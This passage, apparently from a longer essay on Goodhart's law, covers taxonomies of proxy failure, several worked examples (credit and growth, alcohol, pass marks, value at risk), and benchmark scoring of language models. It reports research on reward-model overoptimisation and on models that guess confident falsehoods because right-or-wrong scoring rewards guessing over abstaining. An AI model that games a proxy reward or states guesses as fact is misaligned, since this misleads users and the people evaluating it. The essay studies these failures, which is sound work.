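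The distinction has practical consequences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against a proxy reward model and tracked a "gold" reward model that stood in for the target. They show that when the target and the error are independent and normal, the straight conditional mean curve has the slope

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

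With normal noise, the expected target keeps rising with the proxy, as in the school example, where the slope is 0.8. In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the gold score, which served as the target, rose and then fell, so normal noise alone could not explain the result. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal failure, but its argument doesn't rule out a different kind of noise, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

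Gao and colleagues also show that a single feature can cause more than one type of failure. Suppose longer answers are better in the training data, and the reward model learns to favour length. If extra length helps up to a point and then stops helping, the failure is extremal. If informative answers just happen to be longer, padding an answer doesn't improve it, and the failure is causal. They expect a causal failure to look much like a regressional one in their experiments.

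The extremal type is also broader than functional error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider someone who overlooks an additional cause of the proxy. If that cause varies in the same way as the error the person assumed, it only adds noise and makes regressional failure worse. If it has a different distribution, the result is model insufficiency, and if it acts nonlinearly, a change of regime. The same structural mistake can therefore lead to any of these three failures, depending on details the person has also overlooked.

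In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), David Manheim reserves the causal type for actions that change the causal structure, such as killing birds that eat crops when the birds also eat other pests. A person who is wrong about causes but only selects among existing cases will run into regressional or extremal failures instead. In Shovelain's typology, the bird example could be a plain learning failure, since the causal link from birds to pests existed before anyone acted.

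The adversarial type describes who causes the failure, not how it happens. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it is very broad and that it is defined in terms of agents, while the other types are defined statistically. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. The adversarial type can therefore be set aside for questions about the shape of the link between proxy and target.

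### Sorting by outcome

None of these categories says how the target ends up. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify failures by what happens as someone selects ever more strictly on the proxy. Let

r(m) = Corr(G, M | M > m)

e(m) = E[G | M > m]

The first is the correlation among cases whose proxy value is above a cut-off m, and the second is the average target value among those cases. G_max and G_min are the top and bottom of the target's range, which may be infinite. The conditions apply as m approaches the top of the proxy's range.

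| Outcome | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The proxy stays informative and the target reaches its maximum | r(m) > 0 for all m above some m₀, and e(m) → G_max |
| Benign | The proxy stops being informative, but the target still reaches its maximum | r(m) → 0 and e(m) → G_max |
| Weak | The target stays below some level short of its maximum | e(m) < l for all m above some m₀, with l < G_max |
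| Strong | The target falls to its minimum | e(m) → G_min |

The conditions overlap. With a normal target and an independent normal error, r(m) is always positive but approaches zero while e(m) rises without limit, so this case meets the conditions for both "none" and "benign". Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign. Any "strong" case also meets the condition for "weak". Reading the table from the bottom up and stopping at the first condition that holds removes the ambiguity.

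A failure rated "weak" on the 2025 scale can leave selection highly successful or useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if learning is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average learning of those selected levels off at a constant. That constant is about 0.99 when the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the target's, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. If the error instead follows a power law, the failure is still weak, but the average eventually returns to 0.5.

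El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) used the same words differently, with "weak" meaning a correlation near zero among the top cases and "strong" meaning a negative one. The power-law case was strong by that definition, because its correlation turns negative before it approaches zero. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) mix the two vocabularies. They take "benign" from the newer paper but describe the weak regime as one in which the correlation tends to zero and optimisation becomes useless. But in the normal case, optimisation keeps helping even though the correlation tends to zero.

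The scale describes outcomes in the limit of extreme selection, and real selection stops well short of that. In the second job of the hiring example, average performance falls without bound as the cut-off rises, so the outcome counts as strong. But the results are worse than hiring at random only if the cut-off exceeds 3, and an employer with 50 applicants is unlikely to see a score that high.

### Cause and outcome are separate questions

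The same disappointing outcome can have entirely different causes. In each of these cases, the proxy rises a long way and the average target ends where it began:

- A head teacher rewrites the marks, which have no effect on learning (structure).
- An employer reweights applicants with s = 3 for the job in which high scorers get bored (function).
- A university selects ever more strictly on a score whose error follows a power law, while learning has a ceiling (randomness).

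The same kind of cause can also lead to different outcomes. A functional error can be harmless, as with the wrong exponent for ranking animals, or it can send the target to its minimum, as in the second job. The effects of random errors vary just as widely. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find that a system that learns without accounting for causal structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with its goal, and they distinguish three structures in which this can happen. So we can't predict the damage just by diagnosing the cause, or work out what to fix just by measuring a decline in the target.

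### When the error depends on the target

Some cases are hard to classify even by cause. Suppose a test is accurate for strong pupils, but weak pupils guess a lot, so their scores are more scattered. If a school overlooks this, it is unclear whether it is wrong about the functional form or about the randomness.

Statisticians often write such a relationship as

Y = f(X) + g(X) · N

where N is noise that does not depend on X. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, study models of this form. If X is learning and Y is the score, the changing scatter is part of the function g, and N has the same distribution for every pupil. Shovelain's typology requires this answer, because a noise term in its diagrams may not depend on anything else.

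However, the same move can turn every error about randomness into a functional one. *Causal Inference* (2025) explains that any conditional distribution can be written as a function of a variable's causes and an independent noise term distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and that this split is generally not unique. If U is such a noise term, −log(1 − U) has an exponential distribution, while (1 − U)^(−1/3) exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Someone who expects the first distribution, which has a light tail, and gets the second, which has a heavy one, could therefore be said to have the noise exactly right and the function wrong.

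An example of Majka and El-Mhamdi's shows that this is more than a trick of notation. In one version of it, the error can be written as

ξ = √(1 + E/G)

where the target G and the noise E are independent and both follow the exponential distribution. Neither has a heavy tail, but the error does, exceeding x with probability 1/x², because G is sometimes close to zero. The largest errors therefore occur where the target is lowest, and strict selection on the proxy drives the target towards zero. In the recommender simulation, too, the errors look heavy-tailed, although the designer's only mistake was one number in a formula.

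This can happen even when the spread of the error is constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but a heavier tail where the target is low. Selection eventually makes the average target infinitely bad. A school that compared only the standard deviation of errors for weak and strong pupils would not detect the problem.

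Dividing the error differently between function and noise does not affect selection among existing cases, because the conditional mean curve stays the same. The division matters when one part can change without the other. If the school doubles the number of test questions, luck affects every score less, but weak pupils still guess more than strong ones. It is therefore useful to count as function whatever would remain if the noise came from a different source. By that rule, scatter that depends on the target counts as function, and a heavy tail that is the same for everyone counts as noise.

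The table gives the cause and outcome of failure for five functional forms that can produce a good correlation. The entries apply when the proxy can rise without limit and x and y are constants.

| Shape | Simple form | What people get wrong | Outcome under extreme pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bend outside the observed range | G = M − 0.01M³ | Function (model insufficiency) | Weak if the curve levels off, strong if it falls without limit |
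| A threshold or break | G = M + x up to a, then M + y | Function (change of regime) | None in this form, even if the target drops at a, because it then rises again |
| Several components and a limited budget | G depends on A and B, M only on A | Structure if they overlook B, function if they misjudge how A and B combine | Weak or strong, depending on how much the loss of B hurts |
| An error with a heavier tail than the target | M = G + ξ | Randomness, or function if the error depends on the target | Usually weak if the error is independent of the target, possibly strong if not |
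| A curve that moves when someone acts | The response curve differs from the conditional mean curve | Structure or function, often through non-interference | Any of the four |

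## Curves that bend outside the observed range

A smooth curve looks straight to anyone who sees only a short piece of it. Near a point a, the value of a smooth function at a distance d is

f(a + d) = f(a) + f′(a) · d + ½f″(a) · d² + higher-order terms

The first two terms make a straight line, and the third starts the bend. The third term grows with the square of the distance, so at a tenth of the distance it is a hundredth of the size and easy to miss. At ten times the distance it is a hundred times as large, while the linear term has grown only tenfold. This is the usual reason for what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which an approximation fails outside the region where it was learned.

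Suppose the target is G = 2M − 0.1M², and the observed values of M are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Over this range, G rises from 0 to 6.4, and its correlation with M is about 0.998. The best-fitting line, G = 1.6M + 0.27, is never off by more than 0.27. But the slope of the true curve falls from 2 to 1.2 over the same range, and the line's slope is the average of the two. The curve peaks at M = 10, well outside the observed range, and then declines. At M = 20 the line gives a G of about 32, but the true value is 0.

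Real measurements are also noisy. If each measurement of G had random noise with a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 280 observations for the estimated bend to be two standard errors from zero. Doubling the range of M, so that it ran from 0 to 8, would cut the number needed by a factor of sixteen, to about 18.

### Flattening and turning

Even a detected bend doesn't determine where the curve goes next. The curve G = 16.2 × (1 − (7/9)^(M/2)) stays within 0.02 of the curve above for M between 0 and 4, but it levels off at 16.2 and never falls.

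| M | Straight line | Curve that flattens | Curve that turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 32.3 | 14.9 | 0 |

Someone who pushes M to 20 expecting 32 will get less than that with either curve. If the curve flattens, much of the effort is wasted, but they still have more than twice what they had at M = 4. If it turns down, they end up with less than they had at M = 4. With the same noise as before, it would take about 47,000 observations between M = 0 and M = 4 to tell the two curves apart, even for someone who knew that one of them was right.

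People extrapolate like this in practice. Equitable Growth's *Must-read* quotes the economics writer Noah Smith on a graph John Cochrane used to relate national income to the World Bank's ease-of-doing-business ranking. Cochrane claimed that a country could become five times as rich by moving slightly past the best position on the graph. Brad DeLong fitted quadratic, cubic and quartic curves instead, and the conclusion depended heavily on which curve he chose.

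### Private credit and economic growth

Economists usually measure the size of a country's financial system by private credit, which is lending to firms and households as a percentage of GDP. They want a financial system that puts savings to good use and so raises growth. Private credit is only a proxy for this because it measures how much was lent, not whether the money was put to good use. Studies from the 1990s found that countries with more credit went on to grow faster. The finance industry later used a similar argument against the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital, saying that less lending would mean less growth.

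Arcand, Berkes and Panizza tested whether the relationship turns down in *Too Much Finance?* (working paper 2012, journal version 2015). Using data from 1960 to 2010, they modelled growth in GDP per head as a function of credit and credit squared, along with starting income, schooling, trade, inflation and government spending. If the coefficient on credit is α and the one on its square is β, growth peaks where credit equals −α/(2β). They also fitted flexible curves that did not have to be quadratic.

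| Comparison | Period | Growth peaks when credit reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, quadratic | 1970–2000 | 83% of GDP |
| Countries, flexible curve | 1970–2010 | 76% |
| Five-year periods, quadratic | 1960–1995 | 140% |
| Five-year periods, quadratic | 1960–2005 | 100% |
| Five-year periods, quadratic | 1960–2010 | 90% |
| Industries, quadratic | 1990–2000 | 120% |

The overall estimate was 80–100% of GDP. In 2006, credit exceeded 90% of GDP in 27 countries. The industry comparison tests whether industries that rely on outside finance do relatively better in countries with more credit. It is less open to reverse causation, because one industry's growth is unlikely to determine a whole country's credit.

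Earlier researchers had few observations from the region where the curve might turn. In a typical dataset of five-year periods up to 1990, only 16 observations (3.5%) had credit above 90% of GDP. By 2010 there were 99 (11%). Over the same years, the estimated benefit of credit shrank in models that assumed more credit always helped. In one such model, the coefficient was 1.9 with data up to 1995, about a third of that with data up to 2000, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when later data were included.

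Arcand and colleagues argue that countries had moved further along an unchanged curve, so a model without a bend fitted worse. The quadratic example behaves the same way. If M is spread evenly from 0 to L, the slope of the best-fitting line is 2 − 0.1L, which is 1.6 when L is 4, 1 when L is 10 and zero when L is 20.

They also fitted the models to data up to 2000 and used them to predict growth in 2005–2010. The quadratic model had a mean squared error of 6.3, against 9.4 for the straight line. However, that period favoured a curve that turns down, because the global financial crisis hit several countries with very large financial sectors. When they allowed for banking crises, the estimated peak in calm periods was still 80% of GDP, but the decline was statistically significant only above 180%.

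Arcand, Berkes and Panizza (2026), in *Too Much Finance Redux*, extended the data to 2019, tried every feasible starting year, and generally found a peak between 70% and 120% of GDP. When they followed countries only over ten-year spells ending by 2000, they found no reliable bend and estimated the peak at 210%. Adding the later spells moved the peak to 94% and made the bend statistically significant. An economist using this method in 2000 would have had little warning of a downturn at 94%, although a simpler comparison of countries over 1970–1989 already put the peak at 72%.

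### Does more credit do harm?

In *Too Much Finance, or Statistical Illusion?*, Cline (2015) argues that the downturn may be spurious. Rich countries tend to grow more slowly than poor ones, and they also have more of almost everything. If a model doesn't fully account for their slower growth, a squared term for anything that rises with income can pick up the part it misses. Cline shows that the same method would imply that too many doctors harm growth.

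In *Too Much Finance or Statistical Illusion*, Arcand, Berkes and Panizza (2015) reply that Cline's algebraic proof assumes the sign it is meant to prove. They also show that after allowing for fixed differences between countries and between years, the bends for doctors and research spending disappear, while those for credit and fixed telephone lines remain. To explain the telephone result, they suggest that some countries may have skipped landlines and gone straight to mobile phones. Since hardly anyone thinks that landlines slow growth, a bend that passes this check isn't enough to show that credit does.

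Other choices can also change the result. In *Further Statistical Debate on "Too Much Finance"*, Cline re-examined a separate OECD finding that more finance lowers growth. The effect changed sign when Cline measured income at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, and dropped the controls for fixed differences between countries.

Causation could also run from slow growth to high credit. Chong, Mody and Varela Sandoval (2017), in *Finance and growth*, found a similar bend across 58 countries, at credit of about 95% of GDP. But the poorer countries were mostly on the rising side and the richer ones on the falling side, and among the richer ones, more credit went with slower growth even below 90%. Chong and colleagues suggest that when growth slows, people keep saving, wealth rises relative to GDP, and households use the financial system more to store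 that wealth and borrow. If so, the conditional mean curve turns down, but cutting credit would not raise growth. They consider both directions of causation possible.

Another objection is that countries may not share a single curve. Cho, Desbordes and Eberhardt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of 'Excessive' Financial Development*, plotted income against credit for each of 38 countries whose credit had ever exceeded 92% of GDP. Only 13 showed the expected bend. A curve fitted to all countries together can bend even if most of the individual curves don't.

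They then estimated the effect of spending time above a threshold separately for each country, using countries that had stayed below it to account for common trends. With thresholds from 65% to 120% of GDP, they found no long-run harm to income. VoxEU's *Little evidence for 'too much finance'* summarises an earlier version, in which the average country above 92% did not do clearly better or worse, and the average country above 119% did somewhat better. They acknowledge one weakness in the method, which is that if a crash pushes a country back below the threshold, the losses count against the period below it. They looked for signs that high credit made banking crises more likely and found none.

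There is strong evidence that the early straight-line relationship stopped holding, but much weaker evidence that extra credit does harm, and a curve that flattens would explain much of that weaker evidence. If the curve flattens, a government has little reason to push credit beyond 100% of GDP, but it has a reason to shrink a financial sector that is already larger only if the curve turns down.

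### Bends that come from the method or the data

A quadratic curve can't level off and stay level, so when it is fitted to data that plateau, it can show a decline that isn't there. Suppose G rises from 0 to 1 as M goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 until M = 4. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at M = 2.6 with a value of 1.10 and falls to 0.84 at M = 4, because fitting the steep rise at low M makes the curve bend down at high M.

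Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this problem in a study of 188 workers who rated their use of AI from 1 to 7 and whose supervisors rated their creativity. In the study's quadratic model, creativity rose with AI use and then fell among the heaviest users. But 38% of the workers were between 1 and 2 on the scale, and fewer than 10% were between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers below 2, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy users remained. Simonsohn recommends fitting separate lines to the low and high values and checking that the line for high values slopes down. In this study, it did not reliably do so (p = 0.81). The finance result doesn't depend entirely on this flaw, since the flexible curve also turned down.

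Leaving out data can have a similar effect. *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) restored the top and bottom 10% of observations, which the original graph had left out, and the fitted quadratic curves became much flatter.

A bend can also come from who is in the comparison group. In the U-shaped curve for alcohol and risk of death, some of the non-drinkers had quit because they were ill. Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality*, combined 107 studies with 4.8 million participants and found that 86 of the studies had counted former or occasional drinkers as abstainers. Former drinkers had a 26% higher risk of death than lifelong abstainers. If former drinkers made up 30% of a group of "abstainers", light drinkers with the same risk as lifelong abstainers would have a risk about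 7% lower than the group's.

Before adjustment, people who drank less than 25 g of alcohol a day (about two drinks) had a 15% lower risk of death than abstainers. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted for these errors and for other differences between the studies, such as age and sex, the gap was 7% and no longer statistically significant. In a direct comparison of the studies, drinkers as a whole had a relative risk of 0.98 where both former and occasional drinkers were misclassified, but 1.19 where neither was. People who drank 65 g a day or more still had a 35% higher risk than abstainers after adjustment.

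*Trajectories of alcohol consumption in relation to all‐cause mortality* found a similar pattern among people with heart disease. Former drinkers had a 74% higher risk of death than steady moderate drinkers, while long-term abstainers had no clear excess risk. But *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages* cites a study of 1.93 million adults in England that separated out former drinkers and still found the lowest mortality among moderate drinkers. *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data* also describes the link between alcohol and heart disease as disputed.

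### When extreme values are safe

Extreme proxy values are dangerous in these cases because people don't know the curve there, but sometimes they know it from theory. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi tracked the newly discovered Ceres for 41 days before losing it in the glare of the sun. Many curves would have fitted that short arc. Carl Friedrich Gauss assumed that Ceres followed an ellipse around the sun, as Kepler's laws require, and worked out which ellipse fitted. Astronomers found Ceres again about eleven months later, close to where Gauss had predicted.

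Extrapolating from a theory is reliable only if the theory is right. Mateusz notes that before Kepler, people believed that planets moved in circles at constant speed, and a confident extrapolation from that belief would have gone wrong. But to avoid harm, it is enough to know that the curve never turns down, even if the rest of its shape is unknown.

An experiment can distinguish between the curves without a theory. In the example with M between 0 and 4, one trial at M = 20 would show which of the three curves is right, because they give 32, 15 and 0 there and the noise is only about 1. Even 47,000 ordinary observations could barely do this. A farmer can try a very heavy dose of fertiliser on one plot before using it on the whole farm. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* similarly recommends checking against something other than the proxy before moving far outside the range of past data,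 and treats extremal failures as avoidable mistakes. Such a trial is much harder to run on a country's credit, which is one reason economists are still arguing about it.

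## Thresholds and breaks in the relationship

A smooth bend leaves at least a faint trace in the data before the target turns down, but a break may leave none. Suppose that in Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a change in regime, the boundary is at 10 and the target drops by 6 there:

G = M when M ≤ 10

G = M − 6 when M > 10

Someone who has only seen values of M below 10 finds a correlation of exactly 1 between M and G. If they push M from 10 to 11, G falls from 10 to 5, and M must reach 16 before G is back at 10. A small overshoot here does more damage than a large one, the opposite of what happens on a curve that bends down gradually.

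The correlation can also look reassuring when the data cover both sides of the break. If M is spread evenly between 0 and 12, its correlation with G is 0.76. Yet the top sixth of cases by M, all past the break, have an average G of 5, the same as cases chosen at random. Average G is 7 for the top third and 9 for cases with M between 8 and 10.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two wind examples, with the break in a different place in each. In one, it is in the instrument. Suppose a gauge is accurate up to its design limit of 30 metres per second but shows 32 when the true speed is 40. The force of wind on a roof grows with the square of its speed, so the roof faces 56% more force than an engineer would calculate from the reading. A better gauge would solve this problem.

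In the other case, the break is in the atmosphere. Friction with the ground slows the air near it, so wind speed generally rises with height, and someone who wants more wind is right to build higher. Above the boundary layer, typically a few hundred metres to two kilometres deep, this friction no longer matters much and the rule learned lower down stops applying. Better instruments near the ground would not reveal this, so finding it requires measuring at greater heights or knowing the physics.

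### When the proxy is a step

Sometimes the proxy jumps while the target changes smoothly. Suppose a school has a pass mark of 50, three pupils who would score 20, 48 and 90, and ten hours of tutoring to give out. An hour adds 2 marks for the weakest pupil, 1 for the middle pupil and half a mark for the strongest, who has the least left to learn.

| Who gets the ten hours | New mark | Marks gained | Pupils who pass |
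| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pupil at 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Pupil at 48 | 58 | 10 | 2 |
| Pupil at 90 | 95 | 5 | 1 |

The weakest pupil would learn the most from tutoring, but the pass rate rises only if the middle pupil is tutored. If the school knows exactly what everyone will score, the harm can be small. It can give the middle pupil the two hours needed to reach the pass mark of 50 and the weakest pupil the other eight hours, for a total gain of 18 marks.

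Luck in the exam makes the distortion worse. Suppose each pupil's mark varies around their usual level with a standard deviation of 5. The middle pupil's chance of passing is 34% without tutoring, 50% after two hours and 95% after ten. Ten hours would lift the weakest pupil's chance only from almost zero to 2%. A school that wants more passes now has a reason to spend all ten hours on the middle pupil.

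The pass rate can still be a good way to compare schools. If marks in every school follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, a school with an average of 50 has a pass rate of 50%, and one with an average of 65 has a pass rate of 84%. A parent who chooses between them by pass rate picks the one with the higher average. The pass rate becomes less reliable when a school tries to raise its own, because the school can choose which pupils to help.

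*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines how proficiency thresholds affected test scores in Chicago's public schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect there in 2002, judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a set standard, and the district had introduced similar rules in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils who had done about equally well in third grade. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed.

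The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach's results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied. The weakest pupils may be harder to help, but that alone would make this pattern hard to explain. The study measured test scores, so how teachers divided their time is an inference.

A step in the proxy is appropriate when the target has a step in the same place. For example, if a pilot either can or can't land safely, a pass mark measures what matters. Steps in pay can also be justified in theory. In 1974 the economist James Mirrlees showed that a scheme with only two wages can come close to the ideal when an employer cannot observe effort. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom objected that the employer needs very precise knowledge of the worker's preferences, beliefs and technology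 to set up the scheme, and that small mistakes can make it work badly (recounted in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*).

Making the step's position unpredictable can remove it. If the school drew its pass mark at random between 0 and 100 after the tutoring, each extra mark would add one percentage point to a pupil's chance of passing, whatever their level. The expected pass rate would equal the average mark, and the tutoring would go to the weakest pupil. Ederer and colleagues study a related scheme in which an employer hides which of two tasks will count for more. They find that this can beat a transparent scheme in some conditions, but it makes pay riskier, which workers dislike. A school could also remove the step without a lottery by reporting the average mark.

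### Value at risk

Banks face a similar problem when they summarise a portfolio's risk by its value at risk (VaR). The 99% VaR is the smallest number v for which the probability of losing v or less is at least 99%. It marks the point where the worst 1% of outcomes begin but does not depend on how bad those outcomes are.

Suppose a position gains 1 with probability 0.991 and loses 200 with probability 0.009. Its 99% VaR shows no loss because the chance of a loss is below 1%, but its average result is 0.991 − 1.8, a loss of about 0.8. The table compares VaR with expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes.

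| Position | Average result | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The position above | −0.8 | No loss | 180 |
| The same, but losing 2,000 | −17 | No loss | 1,800 |
| Twice as much of the first position | −1.6 | No loss | 360 |
| Two independent copies of the first position | −1.6 | 199 | 201 |

Making the rare loss ten times as large leaves value at risk (VaR) unchanged. VaR also penalises diversification in this example. With two independent copies of the position, the chance that at least one loses is about 1.8%, which exceeds the 1% threshold, so VaR jumps to 199. A trader who puts everything in one position still shows no loss under VaR, even though the worst outcome is the same as with two positions and more than 100 times as likely.

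VaR works much better if the shape of the distribution never changes. For normally distributed results with an average of zero, VaR is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so a lower VaR always means less risk. Problems arise, as with the pass rate, when people can choose where in the distribution the losses fall.

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued that if regulators limit value at risk (VaR), a bank can use options to cut the losses near the reported quantile in exchange for larger ones beyond it. This lowers the reported risk, but it also lowers the bank's expected profit and makes its worst losses larger. He also argued that models fitted to calm markets are a poor guide to crises, when traders who normally act independently all sell together, and that a rule binding every bank can itself cause this selling.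 His corollary to Goodhart's law was that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, later replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall for banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models. It published the new market-risk rules in 2016 and revised them in 2019. For a normal distribution the two measures are almost the same, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For the first position in the table, VaR shows no loss, but the 97.5% expected shortfall is 71.

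Expected shortfall removes the incentive to hide losses just past a cut-off, but it still depends on rare events that a bank may never have seen. If the example position paid out independently each day, about one year in ten would contain no loss, and an expected shortfall calculated from such a year alone would also show no loss. VaR is easier to check, because a bank can count the days on which losses exceeded it, and the Basel rules still use it for that purpose.

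### Right-or-wrong scoring of language models

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens partly because developers score the models with a step function. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

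"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The paper proves that even error-free training text leads to mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training is supposed to correct these mistakes, partly by teaching the model to admit uncertainty, but right-or-wrong scoring discourages the model from doing so.

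Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the last two the same score of zero, much as a pass mark treats failing scores of 20 and 48 alike.

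A penalty for wrong answers restores the missing distinction. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

Suppose a model has a 100% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each of another 50. If it answers all 100, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong on average.

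| Confidence threshold t | Penalty L | Score if it answers everything | Score if it abstains when unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 50 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the later journal version both give 3. Giving a credit of t for abstaining and no penalty for errors creates the same incentive. Unlike a pass mark, this rule has no sudden jump in expected score. At a confidence just above t, answering is worth only slightly more than abstaining, so a small misjudgement there barely lowers the expected score.

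Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the effect of such scoring with two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

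They also tested whether the scoring rule would discourage developers from adopting a simple remedy. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The scores below are averages over 4,326 questions. In the last two columns, wrong answers lost 1 point and the prompt explained how abstaining would count.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Score with stated penalty | Same, with remedy |
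| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included the penalty, even when the prompt didn't mention it, so the penalty alone was enough to favour the remedy. Telling the models the rule still helped. Without the remedy, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

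The experiment shows which scoring rule favours a cautious model, but not how much hallucination the usual rule has caused, because nobody trained models under different rules and compared them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

### How often leading models guess

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In the late-2026 results, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, came third at 8%, so a model does not need to know much to avoid guessing.

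Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. This implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, which applies only to the fifth of the questions that the model did not get right. A guess with a 60% chance of being right raises the expected net score, but it adds to the hallucination rate if it is wrong.

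Models have improved on this test. In an early round, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had largely mastered. In spring 2026, however, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 knew more than its rivals but admitted ignorance less often.

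Leading developers compete on many of the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to more than 50%. Right-or-wrong scoring may push all of them towards guessing, but developers can clearly resist that pressure, and something other than the scoring must explain why some models guess so much more than others.

### Is scoring really the cause?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that false answers are caused by the transformer, the design behind most language models. They say a transformer only continues patterns in text and has no internal record of what it knows. Where its training data is thin, it fills the gap with something plausible, and different incentives would change only the style of the result. They report that an external checker prevented all false answers in their tests by comparing claims with a structured store of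 facts and forcing the model to abstain when a claim failed.

That result shows that an external checker can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods. "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and a model can learn when to produce it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at judging how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The 4% rates are also hard to reconcile with the claim that incentives and training affect only style. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that 4% is not zero, but their argument better supports the claim that hallucination can't be eliminated than the claim that it can't be reduced.

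A different objection comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims conflict less than they seem to because they treat abstaining differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, so abstaining on a question that has an answer would still count as one, whereas OpenAI treats abstaining as a way to avoid the error.

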